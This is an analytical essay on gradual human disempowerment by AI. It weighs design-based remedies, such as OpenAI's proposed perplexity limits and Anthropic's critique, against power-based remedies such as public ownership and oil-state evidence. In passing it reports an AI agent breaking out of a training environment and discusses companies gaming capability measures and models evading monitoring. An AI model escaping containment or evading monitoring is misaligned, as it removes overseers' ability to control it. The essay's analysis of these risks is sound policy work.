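A test certifies only the version tested. Whoever runs the system can usually retrain it or give it new instructions, so its good behaviour depends on their continuing to want it. OpenAI says in its published principles that it expects to update its positions, and that it can imagine periods when it would have to trade off some empowerment. It promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change, which would let the public know about a change but not prevent it.

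A system can be easy for its owner to change but very hard for anyone else, including the people it affects. Selbst and colleagues warn that "code calcifies", meaning that software fixes one definition of a concept such as fairness, although citizens in a democracy are supposed to be able to keep debating it.

Engineers can place some limits on a system's owner. They can make the system record every change, require approval from two separate bodies or, as Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues propose, refuse illegal orders. These safeguards are worthwhile, but somebody has to appoint the two bodies, and a government with a majority can often make an illegal order legal.

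### Why would anyone adopt a safer design?

Hiring software shows which improvements companies adopt without much persuasion. According to Narayanan, vendors now advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether its product can predict who will do a job well. Journalists who tested one video-interview program found that it gave the same applicant a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A program like this could pass a bias audit if it were equally useless for everyone. Passing would reassure the vendor's customers, even though a proper test of the product might drive them away.

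Appeals and explanations are harder to sell because they require staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when the software makes mistakes, point to small print requiring a human to make the final decision.

Companies and public bodies sometimes fix their systems. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, Amazon scrapped a program that was biased against women's CVs, and a British police force altered its risk tool after complaints that it singled out people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan says none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and the threat of legal action. The best reply for the design framing is that engineers can make the safer version cheaper, so that owners need less pressure to adopt it. But this works only while the aim is compatible with the owner's business.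 A vendor might accept a cheap test for bias, but engineers can't make it cheap for the vendor to give up control.

### A limit on how capable AI may become

The leading AI companies face the same problem with their most powerful systems, since a company that slows down for safety may lose to one that doesn't. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a shared limit.

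Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had prepared the ground a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In its logarithmic form, it is the average surprise per token:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ)

Here p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity is essentially the prediction error that Kasy uses to explain why only rich companies can compete in AI, so the same number can be used to gauge safety and as evidence about concentrated power.

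Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, although they let competitors see where the company stands. He expects new transformative abilities as log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, and says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to set limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

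In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, Altman and Brockman turned this into a proposal about who should control the future. They wrote that AI should maximise "human empowerment" and that this was a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

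Perplexity scores are not directly comparable between companies that divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 20. If one company cuts the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 16, the first model scores 2 per token and the second scores 1.25, so the second looks much more advanced. OpenAI employees quickly replied that adjusting for this would not be hard. One could, for instance, divide by the number of characters instead.

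Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with more serious objections. He welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published Anthropic's own scores and called the measure an excellent research tool. But developers train a model in two stages, and perplexity measures only the first, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and not the second, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards.

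The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined index of abilities and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 on the index to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity (a measure of text prediction) would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

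Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the perplexity score gets worse but the model is no weaker. A limit that covered only pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

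Others had made similar points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this effect in open-weight models. Among models that were equally good at predicting text after pretraining, abilities still rose 52 percent as fast as at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts that one can assume the same of the leading companies, but if it holds for them, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

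There is still disagreement about how easy the measure is to game. In the discussion under his post, Davidmanheim argued that perplexity would be harder to manipulate than most alternatives, although a company could easily do badly on a particular set of texts if it wanted to. Kaplan proposes tracking abilities after all training, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, all together. This would probably make cheating harder, and it is also a typical engineer's response because it tries to fix a poor measurement by adding others.

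### Who would enforce the limit?

Altman and Brockman understand the incentive problem. Constantin reports that when an AI agent broke out of a training environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They also say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, without explaining how it would decide.

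A shared rule raises another difficulty, because competitors who agree to slow down together are agreeing to offer less. In September 2026, two months before the perplexity proposal, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The lawsuit concerns the wider campaign, but any version of the limit would face the same objection, because the companies have to coordinate to remove the incentive to cheat. A government could impose the limit instead.

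Critics could call that regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation that serves itself. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term for a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to let the government block dangerous training. The charge is plausible for rules that are expensive to follow, since large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. It is less plausible for a simple limit on ability, because the leading companies would have to stop while others caught up. Much would depend on who set the limit and whether they could raise it whenever the leading companies were ready to move on.

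A yardstick settles rather little of this:

| Question | What a perplexity limit would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| **Is this model too capable?** | Whether its pretraining score has passed an agreed line. | How much reinforcement learning has added. |
| **Whose wants count?** | Nothing. | Who speaks for society when it sets the line. |
| **Who can change the limit?** | Nothing, though a published number makes a change easier to notice. | Whether companies could move the line themselves. |
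| **Why would companies comply?** | They would all face the same number. | Why a company that gains by staying out would join. |
| **Who enforces it?** | What an inspector would have to check. | Who the inspector is, and what the penalties are. |
| **Do people keep their influence?** | Nothing. | What companies and governments do with models below the line. |

The last row matters most for gradual disempowerment, because a company could sell a ministry a system that replaces its caseworkers without breaking the limit.

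### Influence that leaves no record

Measurement can also change what people value. Courts in the United States use risk scores in sentencing to identify offenders likely to commit more crimes. But keeping dangerous people locked up is only one of the seven traditional purposes of punishment that Selbst and colleagues list, which also include rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A judge who sees a number for danger and none for the other six purposes may start to give danger more weight.

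Much of people's influence leaves nothing to measure. A minister may decide not to cut benefits because she expects her staff would strike or talk to the press. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Because she never makes the cuts, there is no strike or leak to count. If software then replaces the staff, the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose would show AI doing more of the work, but not that the minister had stopped worrying about how her staff would react.

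Researchers can measure such things, though. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson compared freedom with safety by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that no existing risk score can identify people dangerous enough to justify jailing them. An agency could also test for anticipated reactions by giving its staff and its AI agents the same harsh but fictional order and recording who objected.

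### The benefits agency with perfect agents

Suppose the invented benefits agency gets a new specification that removes every fault the design framing reveals. The agents now decide each claim and appeal exactly as the rules require, including claims from people whose illnesses come and go. Many claimants are much better off because they receive money they should have had all along.

Then a new government narrows the definition of disability, and the agents apply the new rule from midnight. No one has made an error. Claimants have still lost several things that the old agency gave them, mostly by accident:

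| What claimants have lost | Could a better specification restore it? |
|---|---|
| A caseworker who could make an exception when a rule produced an absurd result | Partly. The agents could have some discretion, but the minister would decide how much. |
| Officials who learned from their own staff that a rule was hurting people | Largely. The agents could publish regular reports, if the minister allowed it. |
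| An appeal panel independent of whoever made the first decision | No. The same vendor runs both, and a perfect appeal under a bad rule only confirms the refusal. |
| Staff who might resign, strike or leak documents instead of carrying out a cruel policy | Hardly. Agents could refuse illegal orders, but this one is legal. |
| A public agency that could do the work itself if the vendor raised its prices | No. That depends on the contract, and on keeping people who know the job. |

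Some claimants will not regret losing caseworkers' discretion, since a caseworker who bends the rules for one person can refuse another out of prejudice. Narayanan acknowledges that officials may abuse their discretion, but he would keep some of it because no policy can anticipate every situation.

Perfect agents would also deprive claimants of useful evidence. In the 2010s, Dutch authorities used software to help identify suspected welfare fraud, and false accusations led to a scandal that brought down the cabinet in 2021. Narayanan presents this as a failure to give people a way to appeal. The mistakes also gave journalists and politicians something to expose. Claimants at the perfect agency would have no mistakes to point to and would have to persuade the public that the rule itself was wrong.

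Wang asks whether AI is misaligned when its normal operation harms marginalised people. If alignment means following the operator's instructions, the agents are aligned with the minister. A wider definition could include what claimants need, but it would then have to specify what happens when the minister disagrees.

### What the design framing does well

The specification still matters. If the agents are refusing people by mistake, those people need the agents fixed, and a change of ownership would not do that.

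The framing also produces claims that people can check. Pachocki published his proposal on 22 November 2026. By 30 November, Ivanov had estimated how much progress a limit would not affect, and by 4 December, Kaplan had produced pairs of models that such a limit would put in the wrong order. It is much harder to show that a demand for public control of AI would fail, because it is rarely clear what would count as meeting it.

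A requirement can also prevent harm, whereas a lawsuit usually comes after it. If the agency tests its agents on a thousand old cases before switching them on, it can find wrongful refusals before anybody misses a rent payment. A court might order the agency to pay the withheld money two years later, but by then a claimant could have lost their flat.

Once engineers have corrected the agents, the agency can install the new version in every office on the same day, whereas retraining several thousand caseworkers would take months, and some would carry on as before. The same process spreads mistakes and bad orders just as efficiently, so it matters who approves the new version. But a right to a human decision needs some design too. Unless somebody works out how many people the agency must employ to hear appeals, and how quickly they must hear them, claimants could wait a year to use that right.

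## What does the power framing miss?

If the state took over the benefits agency's software, someone else would be responsible for it, but the agents would decide claims as before. A change of ownership works best when somebody gains from other people's loss of influence and also controls the system that causes it. It helps less when competition harms everyone who takes part, or when owners cannot control what they own. Compensation can also leave people dependent on the state that pays it. Much of the history behind the power framing concerns technologies that improved more slowly than AI.

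### Losing influence when nobody gains

Suppose two rival banks are each deciding whether to let AI agents approve loans without a human signature. The table gives invented scores for how well the first bank does by its own standards, which include how well its directors understand the business.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **First bank keeps people in charge** | 3 | 1 |
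| **First bank delegates** | 4 | 2 |

The first bank scores one point more by delegating, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both delegate and each scores 2, although each would have scored 3 if neither had delegated. Anyone asking which bank gained would find that both lost. Giving one of the banks to its employees would not help, because they would face the same rival.

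Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on companies and states. For example, a general who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't.

A defender of the power framing can point out that somebody sells the agents to both banks, and that legislators could require both to keep the signature. Legislators who refuse do share the blame. But the seller's profit isn't what forces the banks to delegate, since they would face the same choice if the software were free.

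Tom Davidson, who has also written about how people could use AI to seize power, doubts that competition could disempower the people at the top. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that only a few states and companies lead in AI and that they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each bank keeps people in charge until the other delegates, and then delegates for good. If δ is how much next year matters compared with this year, a bank prefers to cooperate when:

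3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2

The left side is the value of scoring 3 every year, and the right side is the value of scoring 4 once and 2 every year after that. So cooperation can last if next year matters at least half as much as this one. It is much harder to sustain if neither party can see whether the other has delegated, or if one year's lead could end the contest. Both may be true of military AI.

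Davidson also makes the strongest case he can for the view he doubts. He imagines a world in which many people gain relative to others while humanity as a whole loses control. It has about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their products. People who hand more over to AI get ahead of their neighbours. They come to believe this is right, because they like opinions that justify what they do, and they choose AI assistants that play down the danger. People who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

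### Owners who cannot control what they own

Kasy argues that whoever controls the inputs to AI chooses its objective. But an owner's system can still pursue a different objective, or act too fast for anyone to correct it.

In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes and soon had to sell most of itself to outside investors. Nobody disputed who owned the software, but the staff couldn't work out in time how to stop it.

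Owners can also lose influence slowly. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave Rob Wiblin the example of English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on a huge new source of wealth. Duvenaud also mentioned kings, who began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

The historical comparison has weaknesses. Some aristocrats made fortunes from coal, canals and city land. English kings lost much of their power through violence or the threat of it, as when their opponents executed Charles I in 1649 and drove James II from the throne in 1688. Other people gained in both examples, manufacturers in the first and members of Parliament in the second, and the power framing explains those gains well. For the comparison to hold, AI systems would have to take the place of the manufacturers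 or Parliament.

The law can deal with part of this problem by holding owners liable for damage whether or not they could have prevented it. An owner who has to pay for every mistake has a reason not to switch on a system that nobody can supervise. However, liability works only while courts can identify the harm and make the owner pay, and a gradual loss of influence rarely causes damage that a court can measure in money.

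### Does it come down to misalignment or a few powerful people?

Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. He accepts that people's wages would disappear, but argues that they would still own the capital and receive the income from it, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages too, those wages would fall towards the cost of running them, because it would be easy to make more systems, and they would have little left to save. Governments could also tax what the systems earned.

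Davidson makes similar arguments about culture and the state. AI may produce most films and news, but people with money would still choose what to buy. The heads of the leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and only a few dozen people would have to agree to change course. If the advisers weren't truthful, any loss of power would be due to misalignment. If they were, those few dozen people would keep their influence even if most citizens lost theirs. Davidson guesses that a future in which everybody loses power, even though engineers have solved alignment, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He calls his notes "very rough", and the figure isn't based on a calculation.

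If Davidson is right, the power framing captures the more important half of the problem wherever alignment succeeds, and Kasy's fear of an oligarchy served by AI is better founded than the fear that nobody will be in charge. But the members of this oligarchy might never seize power, in which case laws against coups would not stop them. Davidson notes that they could let markets and competition run while everyone else lost bargaining strength.

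Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Suppose a ministry's AI does what its developer and customer want. If it serves the minister personally, power has moved to the minister. If it serves the ministry's rules and routines, the minister may end up signing whatever it produces, and it is hard to say who has gained power. But if "aligned" means that AI promotes what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, aligned AI could hardly disempower humanity, and Davidson's conclusion follows almost by definition. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* uses the word more narrowly, for AI that serves a given user and developer, and argues that people would still grant such systems more and more power in a vicious cycle.

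Davidson's argument about culture also treats people's tastes as fairly independent of what they watch and read. If AI-made culture changes what people want, their spending is a weaker check on that culture. And owners don't necessarily want to keep control forever. A billionaire might happily accept a century of wealth in return for letting AI run the estate afterwards, especially if rivals did the same.

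Davidson suggests that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them respond. This is more reassuring for owners than for workers, because a union can threaten to strike only while its members still do the work.

### Income without leverage

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI and sharing out the money could make up for lost wages but still leave people powerless. Once most of the government's revenue comes from AI, citizens on state payments are mainly an expense to it. They can still vote, but they have less to withhold from the government, and no wages to fall back on if it cuts the payments.

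Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, including $80 billion in taxes on workers. A strike that stopped a tenth of those taxes would cost it $8 billion. If AI companies paid $95 billion and workers paid $5 billion, a strike that stopped the same share of workers' taxes would cost $500 million. The government would have the same revenue in both cases and could make equally generous payments.

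One answer is to give people shares in AI companies, or in a public fund that owns them, instead of an allowance. This would help because shareholders can vote at company meetings and sue if somebody takes their property. But they rely on the state to enforce those rights, and if it fails to, someone whose labour nobody will pay for cannot earn back what they lost, as a worker could.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled the cut lawful. Alaskans still had some political power, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised larger payments. Most of them also had other income, unlike the citizens Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

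### What oil has done to democracy

Rentier states that depend on oil are the nearest thing to a test of this argument. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with larger oil exports were more authoritarian, both within the Middle East and outside it. Exports of other minerals were also associated with authoritarianism, but exports of other commodities were not. He tested three explanations: rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can pay for a stronger army and police, and oil brings growth without the social changes that usually lead people to demand democracy. The first is closest to what Kulveit and colleagues expect from AI.

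Countries with oil may have other features that keep them authoritarian, such as their history or neighbours. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using records that go back to 1800. They found no "resource curse", in which resource wealth makes countries less democratic, and many of their tests suggested the opposite effect. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, 8 were less democratic when resource income was higher, 19 were more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

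Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. They pointed out that a country's own past cannot show how it would have developed without oil. Oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, but other states did so faster. They counted a country as an oil producer if it produced more than $100 worth per person each year:

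| Period | Yearly chance of becoming democratic, without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| **1800–2002** | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| **1940–1980** | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| **1981–2002** | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Only the gap in the last period is statistically significant. A country that faced the same odds in each of those 22 years would have had a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic without oil and a 29 percent chance with it. For countries that produced more than $500 worth of oil per person, the yearly chance of becoming democratic was only 0.74 percent.

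The timing of oil nationalisation creates a problem for the power framing. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of the profit rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Andersen and Ross think this money helped autocrats survive the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, though they say they cannot prove it. Public ownership took power from foreign companies, but it may also have made rulers less dependent on their own citizens.

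Oil's estimated effect on democracy is modest. On a democracy scale from 0 to 100, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by one point if oil's effect changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. Andersen and Ross think even the larger figure is too low, because it averages authoritarian countries with democracies that oil does not affect.

Most later research supports them. Lall (2017) corrected for missing data and also found a negative effect only after the nationalisations. However, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used more measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect, even after 1980. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative association that varied considerably between regions. A review by Ross (2015) reported "robust" evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian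 regimes last.

Kulveit and colleagues need the stronger claim that a state can stop serving its people even if it starts out as a democracy. The oil evidence gives little support to this. *Oil discoveries and democracy*, by Masi and Ricciuti, found that discoveries harmed democracy in most cases in the long run, but not in countries that were already highly democratic. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and remains a democracy today.

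However, even the richest oil state needs people to serve as soldiers, clerks and teachers. AI could replace these workers as well as the taxes citizens pay, so it might weaken citizens more than oil did. No country has yet gone through this, and researchers cannot tell from the oil studies how much worse it would be.

### Past technologies and the speed of AI

Arguments from history can mislead if AI improves faster than earlier machines did. After machines ruined the handloom weavers Acemoglu and Johnson describe, decades passed before new technologies created new tasks and workers gained political rights. AI might learn the new tasks before people do, and workers might lose their bargaining strength before they organise.

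Acemoglu made one of the best-known cautious forecasts in a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

0.66% ≈ 4.6% × 14.4%

The 4.6 percent comes from estimates that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that using it would pay for itself in 23 percent of those within the decade. The estimate of cost savings comes from experiments with early chatbots. The result depends almost entirely on these inputs. If AI affected half of all tasks and cut their cost by 30 percent, the same formula would give 15 percent.

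AI has since improved much faster than most people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July.

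Acemoglu's inputs now look too low, but his conclusion may still be right. According to Todd, people used AI for about 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025. That is already above the 4.6 percent Acemoglu allowed for a whole decade, but the two figures measure different things, because people also use AI where it saves them little. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. A gain of 0.66 percent over ten years is less than 0.07 percent a year, which would be almost impossible to detect amid normal economic fluctuations, so it will take years to tell whether Acemoglu was wrong about productivity.

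It isn't known whether legal scholars and political economists underestimated AI more than other people. Todd compares superforecasters, the public, AI experts and company leaders, but doesn't score either profession separately. Acemoglu is only one political economist, and writers such as Pistor and Cohen mostly describe how companies hold power without predicting what AI will be able to do by a given date.

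Technical training didn't prevent bad forecasts either. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The leaders of AI companies forecast best and were only slightly too optimistic. But they had inside information and an interest in sounding confident, so their record doesn't show that an engineering degree helps.

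In *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, the film-maker and technology writer Charles Ferguson (2026) accuses mainstream economists of "tunnel vision" about AI, though he also thinks young technologists are too optimistic about its benefits. This is an opinion, and a fair test of it would need dated forecasts from both groups.

Someone who holds the power framing can accept that AI is improving quickly and conclude that new rights and taxes are more urgent. But such rapid progress might also require different remedies. Retraining and new kinds of job are reasonable answers if machines take over some tasks, but they do little for people if machines take over nearly all of them.

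### The benefits agency under public ownership

Suppose parliament buys the vendor's software and records, and the invented benefits agency now runs the agents itself. No supplier can raise the price or keep the records from auditors, and the minister can't blame a contractor for the refusals. These are real gains for claimants, but a lot can still go wrong:

- **The target stays the same.** Ministers also like short waiting times, so the agency may go on counting closed cases. Refusals among people whose illnesses come and go would then continue.
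- **Nobody can check the work.** If the agents decide a million cases a year and a proper review takes half an hour, checking them all would take 500,000 hours, or more than 300 full-time officials. The experienced caseworkers have already left.
- **The agency owns only part of the system.** Its software may still run on a model that it rents from a large AI company, which can change the model or withdraw it.
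- **Competition continues.** The finance ministry compares the cost of each claim with other agencies' costs, and asks why this one still employs people to hear appeals.
- **The state holds everything.** One minister now controls the rules, the decisions, the records and the money that claimants live on.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly a public body can treat people without any private owner in charge. Between 2015 and 2019 a government department used software to look for people who had received too much in benefits. It often took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year:

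assumed income per fortnight = yearly income ÷ 26

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. The software would average her yearly income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight, count that amount even in the fortnights when she earned nothing, and calculate that she owed money. The scheme made unlawful demands of this kind on more than 400,000 people.

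Robodebt's calculation was wrong, and a competent engineer could have corrected it. But officials had received legal advice that the method was doubtful, the government wanted the savings, and the department often left people to prove they owed nothing. Lawyers and claimants stopped the scheme through the courts. This suggests that public ownership is not enough and that claimants should have rights they can enforce against a public owner.

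### What the power framing explains

The power framing is better than the design framing at explaining where organisations adopt AI first and how much care they take. Robodebt's savings went to the government, while the people who received wrong demands lost time and money and suffered worry. They couldn't switch to another benefits office. A bank that made such errors with wealthy customers would lose their business, so it would have a reason to test its software properly even if its engineers were no better than the government's.

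The power framing also explains why some groups can resist. In 2023, American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days. Under their new contract, AI could not count as a writer and studios could not make writers use it. The studios agreed because they still needed scripts. Benefit claimants have at least as much at stake but nothing to withhold, a difference that examining the software would not reveal.

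Finally, the framing helps identify who can block a remedy. Suppose a right to a human decision would cost the vendor $100 million and be worth $60 to each of two million claimants. The claimants would gain $120 million, so the change is worth making. But the vendor could sensibly spend millions on lobbyists and lawyers, while few claimants would give up a day to defend $60. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and argued that large groups usually need an organisation that can reward members or make them contribute. For the claimants, that might be a union or charity they had already joined for another reason, such as help with the forms.

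## Do mixed teams and joint training correct the blind spots?

Engineers can overlook who controls a system, and lawyers and political economists can overlook harms that no owner intends or can stop. For decades, people have tried to correct such blind spots by putting these groups in the same team or teaching each some of what the other knows. Members of mixed teams often cooperate well, but they can do so without changing how they see the problem. Evaluations of joint training have mostly measured attitudes.

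### An AI researcher who tried to reform his field

Philip Agre earned a doctorate in computer science at MIT in 1988 and later became a social scientist. Agre (1997) describes this change in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, a rare first-hand account of someone noticing the assumptions in his own technical training.

As a graduate student he knew little besides mathematics and computing, and he struggled to find anything new to work on because every topic seemed to lead to a few technical solutions that others had already explored. He looked for ideas in philosophy and sociology but couldn't make sense of them, because he read every text as a description of a mechanism.

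The field's vocabulary made its assumptions hard to see. AI researchers at the time explained behaviour by "planning", which as a technical term meant building something like a computer program in the mind and then running it. But they also used the word for any orderly behaviour, so someone who denied that people live by making plans seemed to deny that their behaviour had any order. "Alignment" may have become just as broad. Once researchers apply it to markets and states, a critic who doubts that a government has an objective can sound as if she sees nothing wrong with how it treats people.

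Agre moved beyond his technical training partly by writing down his daily activities in great detail, such as how cutlery slid towards the waste disposal unit as he washed up. From these notes he concluded that people mostly respond to familiar surroundings and do much less problem-solving in their heads than AI researchers assumed. He also stopped translating philosophers such as Martin Heidegger into technical terms and learned their language as it was. Michel Foucault's was the first theory of the history of ideas that helped him, and he could follow it because its structure resembled the technical thinking he already knew.

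Agre's colleagues told him to prove his point by building a better program. He thinks this made some criticisms almost impossible to express, because critics had to put them in the language they were criticising. His fellow student David Chapman, with some help from Agre, wrote a program that played a video game by improvising. Years later Agre realised that the program still represented its world from above, like a diagram, and so repeated one of the confusions they had hoped to escape.

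Agre recommends that researchers keep building systems while studying the history and assumptions of their field. When a project gets stuck, he suggests they ask whether a confused idea is to blame. He also advises them to judge colleagues' work by how well it deals with its own difficulties. He admits that he annoyed people by forcing Heidegger on them.

This is one man's recollection, and few engineers take a year off to educate themselves, as he did. His new view was also about how minds work, so an engineer could follow his advice and remain uninterested in who owns AI. He became a critic of his field even though a foundation that supported military research paid for the first five years of his graduate education. But he says that his and Chapman's paper on the video-game program became popular partly because the American military had started to want autonomous battlefield robots, and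 he cannot tell whether changes in military thinking had influenced the work itself.

*Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) examines Agre's view that AI is a kind of philosophy in mathematical form. Designers of human–computer interaction took up the practical side of this view, and *Reflective HCI Workshop* (Mateas, 2003) publicised an event devoted to it.

### Cooperating without agreeing

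Agre wanted one person to combine both ways of thinking, but cooperation may require much less. In *Trading Zone*, the historian of physics Galison borrows from anthropology the idea that two peoples can trade even if they attach different meanings to the goods, and even to the exchange itself, as long as they agree on the rules. They often develop a simplified common language to do so.

His main example is the radar laboratory that MIT set up in late 1940, where physicists and electrical engineers worked at neighbouring desks. The theoretical physicist Julian Schwinger had to work out how microwaves behave in hollow metal pipes. He started from the full equations for electromagnetic fields, but gradually adopted an engineers' trick called the equivalent circuit. An engineer who needs to know how a loudspeaker affects the rest of a system can replace it, on paper, with a few simple electrical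 components that have the same effect. After the war, Schwinger took a similar approach to the theory of how light and electrons interact, and set aside details that experiments could not measure. What he learned from engineers changed his own field, although he remained a physicist.

A lawyer and an engineer at the invented benefits agency could trade in this way over a log of why the AI agents refused each claim. The engineer wants to find faults and the lawyer wants evidence for appeals. They can agree on what the log should contain and still disagree about whether the real problem is the specification or the vendor's power. Everyone at the radar laboratory also wanted a working radar and could tell when they had one, an advantage the lawyer and engineer lack.

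Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017), in *Trading zones revisited*, describe several other ways of working together, mostly with examples from the search for gravitational waves:

- **Deliverables.** One group buys a product that it has specified in advance. A contractor can install a seismometer beside a detector without knowing what the detector is for.
- **Ambassadors.** Some physicists spent time among astronomers, and could then tell their colleagues how astronomers would react to a plan.
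- **Referred expertise.** A former astrophysicist joins the physicists and brings along what they learned in their old field.
- **Multidisciplinary work.** Many specialists each supply a part without understanding the whole. Collins and his co-authors are pessimistic about this, because the parts rarely fit together unless the manager understands every field involved.

They learned the weakness of deliverables from experience. A software firm they hired to program their experiments would do only what they could specify beforehand and charged extra for anything they discovered later, so they ended up employing a programmer as part of the research team. An AI company that pays a lawyer for a memo on whether its product is legal is also buying a deliverable, and the lawyer may never learn enough to tell the company that it asked the wrong question.

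### How well can people learn another field's language?

A good ambassador needs interactional expertise, a term the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use for fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. People acquire it by talking at length with practitioners. Collins and Evans argue in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) that people who have it can make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's.

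Collins tested this on himself after nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists. He and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, report that seven could not tell and the other two chose Collins. The organisers did not allow mathematical questions and removed obvious stylistic clues, so the test measured only how well he could discuss physics.

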